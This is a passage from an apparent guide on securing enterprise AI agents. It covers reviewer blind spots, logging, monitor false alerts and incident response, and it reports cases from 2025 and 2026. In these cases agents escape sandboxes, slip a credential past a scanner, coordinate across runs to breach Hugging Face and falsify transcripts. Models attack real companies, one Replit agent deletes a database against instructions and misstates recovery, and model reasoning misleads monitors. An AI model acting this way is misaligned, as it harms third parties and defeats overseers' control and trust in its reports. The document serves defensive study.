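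Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks bypassed, the average success rate was still only 0.09%, so almost all the protection came from the models themselves. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which also keeps the sandbox on. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test. Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation of the Claude result before treating the problem as solved.

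### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

A company could add a second reviewer and block an action if either one objects. The share of harmful actions that pass is then

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If two reviewers each miss 17% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, both will miss about 3% (0.17 × 0.17). But a similar model given the same transcript may well misread the same phrase as consent. If the second reviewer also misses 12 of every 17 actions that the first missed, 12% of harmful actions will pass, about four times as many.

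Vaughan (2026) raises this concern about Codex, whose reviewer belongs to the same model family as its main agent. He cites data suggesting that AI products leave fewer comments on their own code than on other products' code. This is weak evidence that the reviewers miss dangers, since the products' own code could also have fewer faults.

Anthropic's study with paid testers directly measured how much a person's misses overlap with a model's. Auto mode's classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught 13.6% of these, or about 16, but they caught six. Adding the human reviewer would therefore have reduced the misses from 116 to 110, rather than to 100. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

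A second reviewer can increase misses if the system blocks an action only when both reviewers object. Auto mode's two stages work this way. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on the 52 real actions.

A second check is most useful when it draws on different information. A clerk who phones Brandt Pumps can learn that the supplier never changed banks, but another model reading the same email cannot. It also helps if the second check uses a different method. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks data flows instead of using a language model. With one agent, it reduced harmful effects from 52 to 6 in 120 attack runs, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100.

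### When a model can replace the person

An automatic reviewer is usually the better choice for actions that the company can easily undo. A miss leads to some repair work, and a false alarm usually means one retry. Constantly asking people for approval would use up attention they need for more serious decisions. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the tester study, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

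An edit is not always reversible, even if the file can be restored. Ji and colleagues found that agents could achieve the same effects as dangerous commands by editing files inside the project. If another program reads an edited file and deletes a database as a result, restoring the file will not bring the database back.

The case for human approval is stronger when an action is irreversible, but only if the person has the time and information to judge it. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But a tired employee who approves everything may well be a worse reviewer than a model. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on several cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files, most often when neither a sandbox nor Auto-review was in place. An automatic reviewer would be a clear improvement on having neither, even if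 a careful person would be better still.

The two can also share the work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an early system at Nuro, a self-driving company, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. At the invented company, the division might look like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
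| Read a purchase order for the current invoice | Nothing changes | Existing access rules |
| Edit an ordinary file in a coding project | Usually | No review, unless another program will act on the file |
| Email a supplier about a missing order number | No, but the likely harm is small | Automatic reviewer, after the mailbox tool checks the recipient |
| Pay an approved account within the order's balance | Sometimes | Gateway rules |
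| Pay a new bank account | Often not | A clerk, after phoning the supplier |
| Send the full price list to an outsider | No | A rule refuses it |

When a supplier changes its bank account, the company could let an automatic reviewer refuse the payment but allow only a clerk to approve it. If ten suppliers changed accounts in a day and each check took five minutes, the clerk would spend 50 minutes on them, compared with 33 hours to review every invoice.

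## Recording and monitoring what agents do

A clerk who checks the ten invoices a day with changed bank accounts never looks at the other 1,990. Those are approved or rejected under the gateway's rules, which would allow payment for pumps that never arrived. To notice such a payment, or work out afterwards how it happened, the company needs records of what the agent did and a way to pick out the runs to review.

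### What each set of records shows

The harness log is the fullest account of a run and the best place to look for the reason behind an action, because it can hold the whole trajectory, from the supplier's email to the final payment request. However, the log may not exist. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes security tests that IBM researchers ran on two proprietary agent products in 2025 and reports that developers did not always log the agents' internal steps.

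The harness also records only what passes through it. If the model asks to run a Python script, the log contains the script and its output, but not the other programs and files that the script used. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports an estimate from Sysdig, a security company, that the operating system runs about seven processes for each action in an agent's log. Sysdig gave this figure when it launched a product that records those processes, so it has an interest in making the gap look large.

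Operating-system events record which programs started, which process started each one, which files they opened and which connections they attempted. Knowing what started each process usually lets a reviewer tell an agent's commands from an employee's, even when both use the same login. The events don't show why a command was run. Reading a supplier's spreadsheet looks the same in the record whether the agent is adding up an invoice or collecting prices for a competitor.

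Strong isolation makes these events harder to collect. From the host, a microVM looks like a single process, and code inside it could tamper with any recording software there. The company can accept this for the accounts-payable agent because the microVM has no network connection and returns only a total. The harness can save the attachment, the script and the total outside the microVM, so anyone who doubts the result can rerun the script.

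The gateway log contains every request that reached the gateway, the authority behind it and the decision. If a program sends a payment to the bank by another route, the payment will not appear in the gateway log, but the connection may appear in the network log. Network logs list destinations, times and amounts of data. They usually omit the content, since most traffic is encrypted, and they contain nothing about actions that stay on one machine. Because the Python shell should have no network connections, a single attempt to connect justifies an alert.

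Only the affected system's records can confirm what an agent's action changed. A bank statement might show that $4,200 left the account, and a ledger that a supplier's record changed. Neither contains the email that led the agent to act, and if the agent uses a clerk's login, the ledger will attribute the change to the clerk.

A company may collect several of these records and still miss an agent's misbehaviour. In the IBM tests, the development teams relied on monitoring from cloud systems that had previously hosted conventional applications. According to Eykholt and colleagues, this monitoring did not flag malicious activity because the agents' actions came from trusted internal services rather than outside addresses.

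### Joining the records of one payment

OpenAI lists the minimum a company should collect about an action: who started the work, which agent acted and on what task, the relevant context and policy, the tool and destination, any approvals and enforcement decisions, and the result. For Brandt's $4,200 payment, the record might look like this:

| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time of request | 09:00:31 | Gateway |
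| Started by | Mail software, under the head of accounts payable's standing authority | Identity service |
| Agent and run | Accounts-payable agent, version 6, run 417 | Harness |
| Context | References to the stored email and purchase order | Harness |
| Action | Pay $4,200 | Gateway |
| Destination | Brandt's approved bank account | Gateway's own records |
| Decision | Allowed under policy version 9, no approval needed | Gateway |
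| Result | Accepted at 09:00:33, payment reference P-5520 | Bank |

Each value should come from the system that can record it most reliably. The run number links the harness and gateway entries. Tracing systems do this more generally with a trace ID, which the first service creates and each later service passes on. Each step in the trace is called a span. Connectors have often broken this link. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains that the agent would produce one trace and the connector's server another, with nothing to connect them. If the agent and the server both pass on the trace ID, the server's spans appear beneath the call that caused them. The bank will not store the company's trace ID, so the gateway should include its own reference in the payment instruction and look for it on the bank statement.

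Once the records are joined, the company can look for entries that appear in one record but not another. If a payment on the bank statement has no gateway entry, something paid the supplier by another route. If the gateway allowed a payment that never reached the statement, the payment failed or is still pending. If the agent told a supplier that it had paid but never sent the gateway a request, what it said was false. Sysdig's chief technology officer similarly argues that a disagreement between an agent's account and its actions is itself a detection. These comparisons don't require anyone to judge whether the payment was sensible.

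### A common format that is still changing

OpenTelemetry, a project that develops open standards for collecting data about running software, proposes common names for many of these fields in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. They define operations such as invoking an agent or executing a tool, and fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the model and the number of tokens. Using them makes it easier to compare agents from different suppliers. A company will probably have to add its own fields for the person behind the task, the policy version and any approval.

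The field names in the OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions can still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, where their status is "Development", and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. Greptime notes that version 1.37 had already replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. After such a change, a security rule that searches for the old name finds nothing and raises no error. The company should record which version each tool uses and send a test event through every rule after an update.

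Greptime calls building on the conventions now "a reasonable bet", and Wang also favours adopting them while paying attention to versions. Both sources come from companies that sell products for handling this data. The advice still seems sound, because unrecorded events are lost for good and a company can rename fields later.

Records that use the format can still be incomplete, because a span exists only if someone has programmed the harness or tool to produce it. Tracing systems also often keep only a sample of traces to save space. Keeping one run in ten is fine for measuring response times, but it would discard about nine in ten harmful runs.

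### Protecting the records and the people in them

An agent that can edit its own log can hide what it did, so Anderson's requirement that a control be tamper-proof also applies to records. Each system should immediately send its log entries to storage where the agent's credentials do not allow changes or deletions. The agent's administrators should not be able to change or delete entries either.

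The storage system can also chain the entries together. For each entry rₙ, it computes a fingerprint hₙ that depends on the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ),

where H is a cryptographic hash function. Anyone who alters an old payment record changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone has to keep a recent fingerprint elsewhere, since an intruder who controls the storage could otherwise recompute the whole chain. The chain also cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it.

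The gateway should write one log entry before it sends a payment and another when the bank replies. If it crashes in between, the company can see from the first entry that a payment may have gone out. If the gateway cannot write the first entry, it should refuse the payment, as it does when any other check cannot run.

How long to keep the records depends on how long harm can stay hidden. If the agent changes a supplier's bank details in March and a clerk first uses them in April, a log that goes back 14 days will not explain the change. A duplicate payment might come to light only in the annual audit. The records contain other people's information, which is a stronger reason to delete them than lack of space. Space is unlikely to be a problem, because at 200 kilobytes a run, the company's 2,000 daily runs would take up about 146 gigabytes a year.

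An agent's records can contain names, phone numbers and bank details from supplier emails, or private messages from an employee's inbox. OpenAI recommends keeping the references and decisions that reviewers need and as little of the content as possible. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave message content out by default. Greptime explains that a company can add it to the trace, where anyone with access to traces can read it, or put it in separate storage with its own access rules and leave only a reference in the trace. The OpenTelemetry specification recommends separate storage for sensitive data. Wang advises deciding, before collecting any content, who may retrieve it, where it may go and how long the company will keep it.

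The invented company could keep payment decisions for as long as its other financial records, and delete the emails after six months. If the chained log contains only a fingerprint of each email, deleting the email leaves the chain intact.

Removing too much from the records would make them useless for monitoring. If software replaces every bank account number with the word "redacted", nobody can tell when the account in an email differs from the one in the ledger. Replacing each number with its own consistent code hides the numbers while still showing which ones differ.

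### Rules, baselines and models that read the run

A fixed rule raises an alert when the records meet a condition that someone wrote in advance, such as a connection attempt from the Python shell. Rules are fast and need little compute, and an investigator can find out exactly why one raised an alert, but rules cover only what their author thought of.

A baseline monitor flags behaviour that is unusual for a particular agent. If a normal run reads one to five ledger records, a run that reads 300 will stand out even though nobody wrote a rule about it. A single duplicate payment will not stand out, because it looks like any other payment.

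Baselines also go out of date. Sysdig points out that an agent can pick up a new skill or connection halfway through a job, and a new model may do the same work in different steps. The company should keep a separate baseline for each version of an agent and expect more false alerts after an update. If the agent was already misbehaving when the company measured the baseline, the misbehaviour will count as normal.

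A model that reads the trajectory can compare the agent's actions with its task. It might detect that an agent read Brandt's prices and then emailed them to a competitor. But reading whole runs takes more compute than applying rules, and the model's mistakes are harder to predict. An attacker's email may also contain instructions aimed at the monitoring model.

Harm spread over many runs is harder to find than harm done in one. Suppose an attacker sends 200 invoices and gets the agent to disclose one price in each reply. Each run looks almost harmless, so a monitor that reads one run at a time could miss them all. Counting the prices sent to each address over a month would expose the pattern.

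| Event | Fixed rule | Baseline | Model reading one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Python shell tries to open a connection | Catches it | Probably catches it | Only if the trajectory includes the attempt |
| One run reads 300 ledger records | Only if someone set a limit | Catches it | Probably catches it |
| The agent emails Brandt's prices to a competitor | Only if the records label the prices | May miss it | Probably catches it |
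| 200 runs each disclose one price | Only with a running total | Catches it if it counts across runs | Probably misses it |
| Brandt bills for pumps that never arrived | Only with delivery records | Misses it | Only with delivery records |

If nobody records deliveries, no monitor can tell from the company's data that the pumps on an invoice are missing, however good its analysis.

### Why most alerts are false

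Because harmful runs are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a company has 2,000 runs a day and one run in 10,000 is harmful, which is about one harmful run every five days. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag nine in ten of the harmful runs, along with about 20 harmless runs every day.

Precision, the share of alerts that concern a harmful run, depends on the recall R, the false-positive rate F and the share of runs that are harmful, b:

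precision = R × b / (R × b + F × (1 − b))

= 0.9 × 0.0001 / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.9%.

An investigator would review about 111 false alerts for each genuine one. At ten minutes per alert, the false alerts would take more than three hours a day.

| Recall | False-positive rate | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 20 a day | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 20 a day | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2 a day | 8% |
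| 90% | 0.01% | 1 every five days | 47% |

Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current value would raise the precision, the share of alerts that flag harmful runs, to about 8%, while catching every harmful run would hardly change it. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about intrusion detection systems, concluding that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate limits their performance. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alert by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare intrusions are.

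The same monitor's precision changes with the share of runs that are harmful. If a wave of malicious invoices made one run in 100 harmful, the monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 48%. In a vendor's test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless runs, its precision would be about 99%. A company choosing a monitor should therefore ask for its recall and false-positive rate, and calculate the precision from its own estimate of how often its runs are harmful.

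It should also check whether published rates are per action or per run. In Anthropic's test, Claude Code's auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If an invoice run contains eight actions and the errors are independent, about 3% of harmless runs would have at least one false alarm, or around 63 a day.

Running two models in sequence, as auto mode does, can reduce both cost and false alerts. Suppose a cheap model flags 95% of harmful runs and 5% of harmless ones. A more capable, more expensive model then examines the flagged runs with extra information, keeping 95% of the harmful ones and clearing 98% of the harmless ones. The company would still catch about 90% of harmful runs, with about two false alerts a day, and the expensive model would read about 100 runs a day instead of 2,000.

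### Monitoring at Snowflake and OpenAI

In October 2026, Snowflake, which sells a data and AI platform, described a detector with this structure. Software first removes access keys and user identities from each trajectory. A lightweight model then screens the trajectories, and a more capable model examines the flagged ones, taking into account the user's role and permissions. Both models return a decision with supporting evidence, a short explanation and a confidence score.

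A three-week internal trial covered about 6,000 sessions by staff who test security by attacking systems. The detector initially found potentially risky activity by every participant, but raised no alerts once it took into account the authorised scope of their work. This suggests that context can prevent many false alerts. The trial doesn't show how well the detector would catch an attacker, and the same context might prevent an alert if someone hijacked a tester's agent.

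In a separate trial on about 12,000 trajectories from engineering staff, the detector flagged three people. Snowflake confirmed one case, in which a rogue agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two people were doing software development that resembled network scanning. Three reasoning models also reviewed every trajectory, including those the detector had cleared, and human reviewers examined the cases where the models disagreed. This check can find some of the detector's misses, but human reviewers would not see a harmful run that all three models labeled harmless.

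Snowflake now processes about 18,000 internal trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. If one trajectory in 10,000 were harmful, there would be about 1.8 a day, so even if the detector caught them all, only 5% of 36 daily flags would be correct. The volume and flag rate are Snowflake's own figures, published ahead of a product release without figures for recall or the delay before an alert.

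OpenAI added trajectory monitoring after failures during its internal use of an unreleased model that can work for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which the model was supposed to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results on GitHub, following the benchmark's instructions. In another case, a scanner blocked a credential, and the model then got the credential past the scanner. These cases don't show how often ordinary enterprise agents behave this way.

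The model openly described the credential workaround in its comments and written reasoning, where a monitor could have read it. But AI developers report that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable signal, so a monitor also needs to evaluate the model's actions.

After pausing access to the model, OpenAI built a monitor that checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alert was false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and made its sessions easier for users to inspect.

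OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more misaligned actions", and the company judged all the misses to be low in severity. It gives no counts or false-positive rate, and the model did not necessarily misbehave in the same way each time. One missed command could have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out first. A company running the model on a shared production server would have good reason to consider that miss serious.

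OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. That is encouraging, but OpenAI could not have reported a circumvention that nobody detected. The company had deliberately made the first version cautious and was still trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

### Whether an alert comes in time

An alert can prevent harm only if someone acts before the effect is complete. Suppose the invented company's monitor looks for finished runs every 15 minutes and takes a minute to check each one, and an analyst responds to an alert within 20 minutes. Up to 36 minutes could then pass between the end of a run and the analyst's response. The bank accepted Brandt's payment two seconds after the agent requested it, so an alert from this monitor would have come too late to prevent that.

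The payment limits might not give the analyst more time. The gateway allows 40 payments an hour but doesn't spread them out. With enough unpaid orders, hijacked runs could send 20 payments of $5,000 within a minute and reach the $100,000 daily limit before the monitor had read anything. The alert might help the company recover the money and prevent further payments the next day, but only the daily limit would have capped the first day's loss.

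Agents can also react quickly to obstacles. Help Net Security cites Sysdig's account of a ransomware campaign in which an AI agent diagnosed and fixed its own failed login in 31 seconds. Other harms take longer. The OpenAI model worked on its sandbox for an hour, so a monitor that checked every ten minutes would have had several chances to pause it. If an agent changes a supplier's bank details a week before the next payment, even a daily check could be early enough.

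Delaying an action's effect is often easier than speeding up the monitor. Most suppliers are used to waiting weeks for payment, so the gateway could hold each approved payment for an hour before sending it to the bank. The monitor and the analyst would then have time to stop a bad one. The analyst could properly investigate two false alerts a day, but with 20 would be more tempted to release the payments without looking.

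The company could also let the monitor pause a run itself, which would remove the analyst's 20 minutes from the delay. The payment would still have to wait for the monitor to check the run. With a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor would hold up about 20 legitimate invoices a day. Suppliers would probably never notice these delays, but customers would notice if they were waiting for an agent to answer them.

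## Responding when a control fails, with cases from 2025 and 2026

When a monitor's alert is genuine, pausing the run may not end the harm, because the agent could already have started work elsewhere or passed on a credential. The company has to decide in advance who will respond and what they may switch off.

OpenAI's guide counts as an incident any failure or misuse that creates an unauthorised effect or plausibly could, so even a payment that the gateway refused may deserve a response. The guide divides the response into four stages (stop, contain, recover and learn) and treats revoking an agent's authority as a separate operation from stopping it. For the accounts-payable agent, this suggests six steps:

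1. Stop the run, and stop similar runs from starting.
2. Revoke the run's tokens and any authority it passed on.
3. Block the tools, destinations and records through which the harm could continue.
4. Establish which effects the agent completed.
5. Repair what it changed and replace any exposed credentials.
6. Restart once a named person confirms that the agent meets conditions the company set beforehand.

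### Why stopping and revoking are separate

Suppose someone takes over Brandt Pumps' mailbox and sends a forged invoice with hidden instructions. The agent emails Brandt's prices to a competitor and requests three payments of $4,000 on Brandt's open orders. At 14:00 an analyst sees the alert and stops the harness, so the model gets no further turns.

This has no effect on the ledger token that the identity service issued at 13:56. The ledger accepts any token with a valid signature until it expires after ten minutes, and doesn't check whether the run that received it still exists. If the agent gave the token to a helper agent, the helper can keep using it until 14:06.

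Revoking the token leaves the opposite gap, because actions already under way can continue. The gateway checks a token only when the agent requests a payment. If it approved the three payments at 13:57, it will send them to the bank after the one-hour delay, at 14:57, even if the token has been revoked by then. An email in the mail server's queue will also leave, and a script on another machine will run until it next needs a credential.

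Revocation can take time to spread as well, because a service that checks tokens on its own can keep accepting a revoked token unless the identity service notifies it. OpenAI wants a suspension to stop new tokens, end the affected tasks and sessions, and notify the services that accept the old tokens. Short token lifetimes limit the damage if a notification doesn't arrive.

The analyst also has to consider invoices that haven't been processed yet. The company starts about 83 runs an hour, each with new tokens. If the attacker has sent 50 emails, stopping one run leaves 49 emails to be processed. She can hold all mail from Brandt or, if she doesn't know how far the attack extends, stop the mail software from starting any runs.

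OpenAI advises revoking the narrowest affected authority, which lets useful work continue. But early in an incident, nobody may know which authority that is. The invented company could have the gateway refuse all requests for an afternoon and narrow the block later. A customer-service agent would be harder to switch off.

Software can take some of these steps without waiting for the analyst. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to pre-approved containment actions with clear bounds. Under that limit, software could close the gateway, but another agent could not decide which ledger records to delete.

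### From containment to restart

Containment should preserve evidence. The company normally deletes each invoice's microVM when the run ends, so the responder needs to save its disk first. She should also mark everything the run wrote to the ledger as untrusted before another run reads it.

The next task is to separate what the agent attempted from what it completed. OpenAI bases severity on the completed effects, the harm still possible, and whether other deployments are exposed. At 14:10, the invented company's findings might look like this:

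| What the agent tried to do | Where the company checks | State | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email Brandt's prices to a competitor | Mail server | Completed | Tell Brandt, since nobody can recall the email |
| Make three payments of $4,000 | Gateway and bank | Waiting until 14:57 | Cancel them |
| Pay a new bank account | Gateway | Waiting for a clerk | Reject the request |
| Save a note in Brandt's ledger record | Ledger | Completed | Remove it and find any runs that read it |

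The company should search the agent's records back to the first time the attacker could have reached it, which may be weeks before the alert. It should also search the records of other agents that read mail from Brandt or rely on the ledger.

Deciding when to restart is harder, because a system can work normally while the cause of the incident remains. The company could wait until it has explained how the email led to each effect, replaced every credential the run could have exposed, and confirmed that an enforced control now stops a harmless replay of the attack. If the company can't explain the incident, it could restart the agent with less authority, so that the agent prepares payments and a person releases them.

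OpenAI recommends running response drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data. A drill would also show whether the two-hour stopping time used to calculate the invented company's $400,000 figure is realistic.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The test, called ExploitGym, ran each agent in its own container, with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact the other agents. The agents could install software from an internal package store. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the models without the safeguards of its commercial products to measure their full ability.

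The network restrictions depended on the package store doing nothing except supplying packages. But the store had its own internet access, many agents shared one credential for it, and it contained flaws that neither OpenAI nor the store's developer knew about. The agents used it to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet.

OpenAI had several chances to notice:

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
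|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the evaluation and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An outage revealed that agents had administrator access to the package store | OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
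| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity involving the package store's credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and connected them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The agents regained internet access on 8 July, one day after the evaluations resumed, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The alert that led to the discovery came 11 days after they regained access. OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in nine days after it began and about eight weeks after its own team first saw the warning signs. The company disclosed its role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

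Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The June alert is an example of a warning it failed to act on. The monitoring worked, and the responders traced the activity to the right evaluation, but they let it continue, a decision that a more sensitive monitor would not have changed.

The July restart shows the danger of repairing only the known fault. OpenAI had blocked the flaw behind the administrator access, removed exposed credentials and cleared the message board. But it had not yet understood that agents in separate runs were working together to get around its restrictions. After the restart, the agents soon found other flaws and built another message board.

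Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a group of its systems. They also used an account belonging to another company's customer and broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Inside OpenAI, the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, but OpenAI says they did not affect its customers' data or its products.

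METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test would score them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

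METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A responder therefore cannot rely on the transcript alone.

OpenAI's response was outside the scope of METR's investigation, so METR's findings do not confirm OpenAI's account of it. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the investigators also could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

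Containing the incident took OpenAI much longer than stopping the evaluation. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories used for messages. By 23 July, teams reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down another version.

Revoking the agents' credentials had not been enough either. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind, including a key for signing credentials, and used it to regain administrator access. An attacker with the signing key can create new valid credentials, so revoking the existing ones achieves little until the company also replaces the key.

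OpenAI now requires VM-based sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code from models, and has tightened network access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

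OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have left ample time for a 30-minute decision. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly it would notice an unfamiliar one.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in an environment built by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access and asked them to break into a fictional target. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment was connected to the internet, so the models could get online without breaking through an isolation boundary. Neither company had checked thoroughly enough to discover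 the connection.

Anthropic found the problem only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its own tests. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. The earliest dated from April, about three months before the review. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office argued that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

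In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One of the systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. The public package registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

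Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected companies on 27 July, though it could not immediately reach one of the companies. The two it reached had not noticed the activity.

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs but missed some that also had internet access. While gathering material for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, about seven months after it happened. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its cyber evaluations, and found nothing else of similar severity.

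A company that searches only the runs it believes had access may repeat the mistake that caused the incident. At the invented company, the responder should start with network and gateway records, which may show activity from a run that nobody expected to have access.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, largely because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After further tests, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to cause harm to complete the task. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, adding clearer signs that the systems were real, and its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

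An agent's explanation of its own actions can mislead both investigators and monitors. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing transcripts after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The classifiers used in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic tested.

Since the incidents, Anthropic has expanded its monitoring, hardened its test environments, set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and agreed to an independent investigation by METR. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes these incidents from an AISI test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so correcting a network setting would not have prevented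 that failure.

### Two cases from business software

Ordinary business use has produced simpler failures. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, which provides tools for writing and running software. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's production database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

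The instruction was an advisory control, and the agent still had permission to delete the data. By his public account, Lemkin discovered the loss himself. The agent told him he could not restore the database, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones and add a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything.

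An enforced rule would have prevented the deletion. Lemkin's recovery also shows why a responder should try the backup system before believing what an agent says about whether data can be restored.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's email and documents. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider's email could make Copilot disclose internal data without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft's existing defences were supposed to block instructions in such an email and stop data from leaving.

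The researchers demonstrated the EchoLeak flaw and reported it privately to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers before they published their findings in June 2025. Microsoft said no customers had been affected. Customers could not have fixed the flaw themselves because Microsoft ran the service, but they could limit which documents Copilot could read.

### What the test incidents mean for companies

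The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened in developer tests with reduced safeguards, and both companies had told their models to attack a target. A business therefore can't use these incidents to estimate how often an invoice agent will break into another company. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with its production harness and instructions. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that the incident rate in these tests greatly overstates the risk in ordinary use.

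The mistakes in confinement are much easier to repeat. A company may, as OpenAI did, block an agent's internet access but let it reach an internal service that can itself connect to the internet. It may also accept a supplier's assurance that an environment is isolated, without testing whether a connection can be made from inside. A company can make either mistake even if the agent has no instructions to attack anything.

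At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Impossible tasks can also arise in ordinary work. For example, the invoice agent might receive a damaged attachment or an order number that doesn't exist. It needs an acceptable way to report that it cannot finish, and the company should not count every such report as a failure.

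The response failures carry over most directly because they resulted from people's decisions. An employee who sees an agent doing something forbidden needs to know whom to tell, and that person needs the authority to stop the run. At the invented company, an analyst who notices the agent reading unrelated suppliers' records should be able to pause it without first proving that it has caused harm.

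The affected companies also provide some evidence about detection on real production systems. Hugging Face announced its intrusion five days after it began, and the package registry removed the malicious software within about an hour. The two companies that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. These cases are too few to establish a typical detection time, but they suggest that the invented company's two-hour estimate is optimistic.

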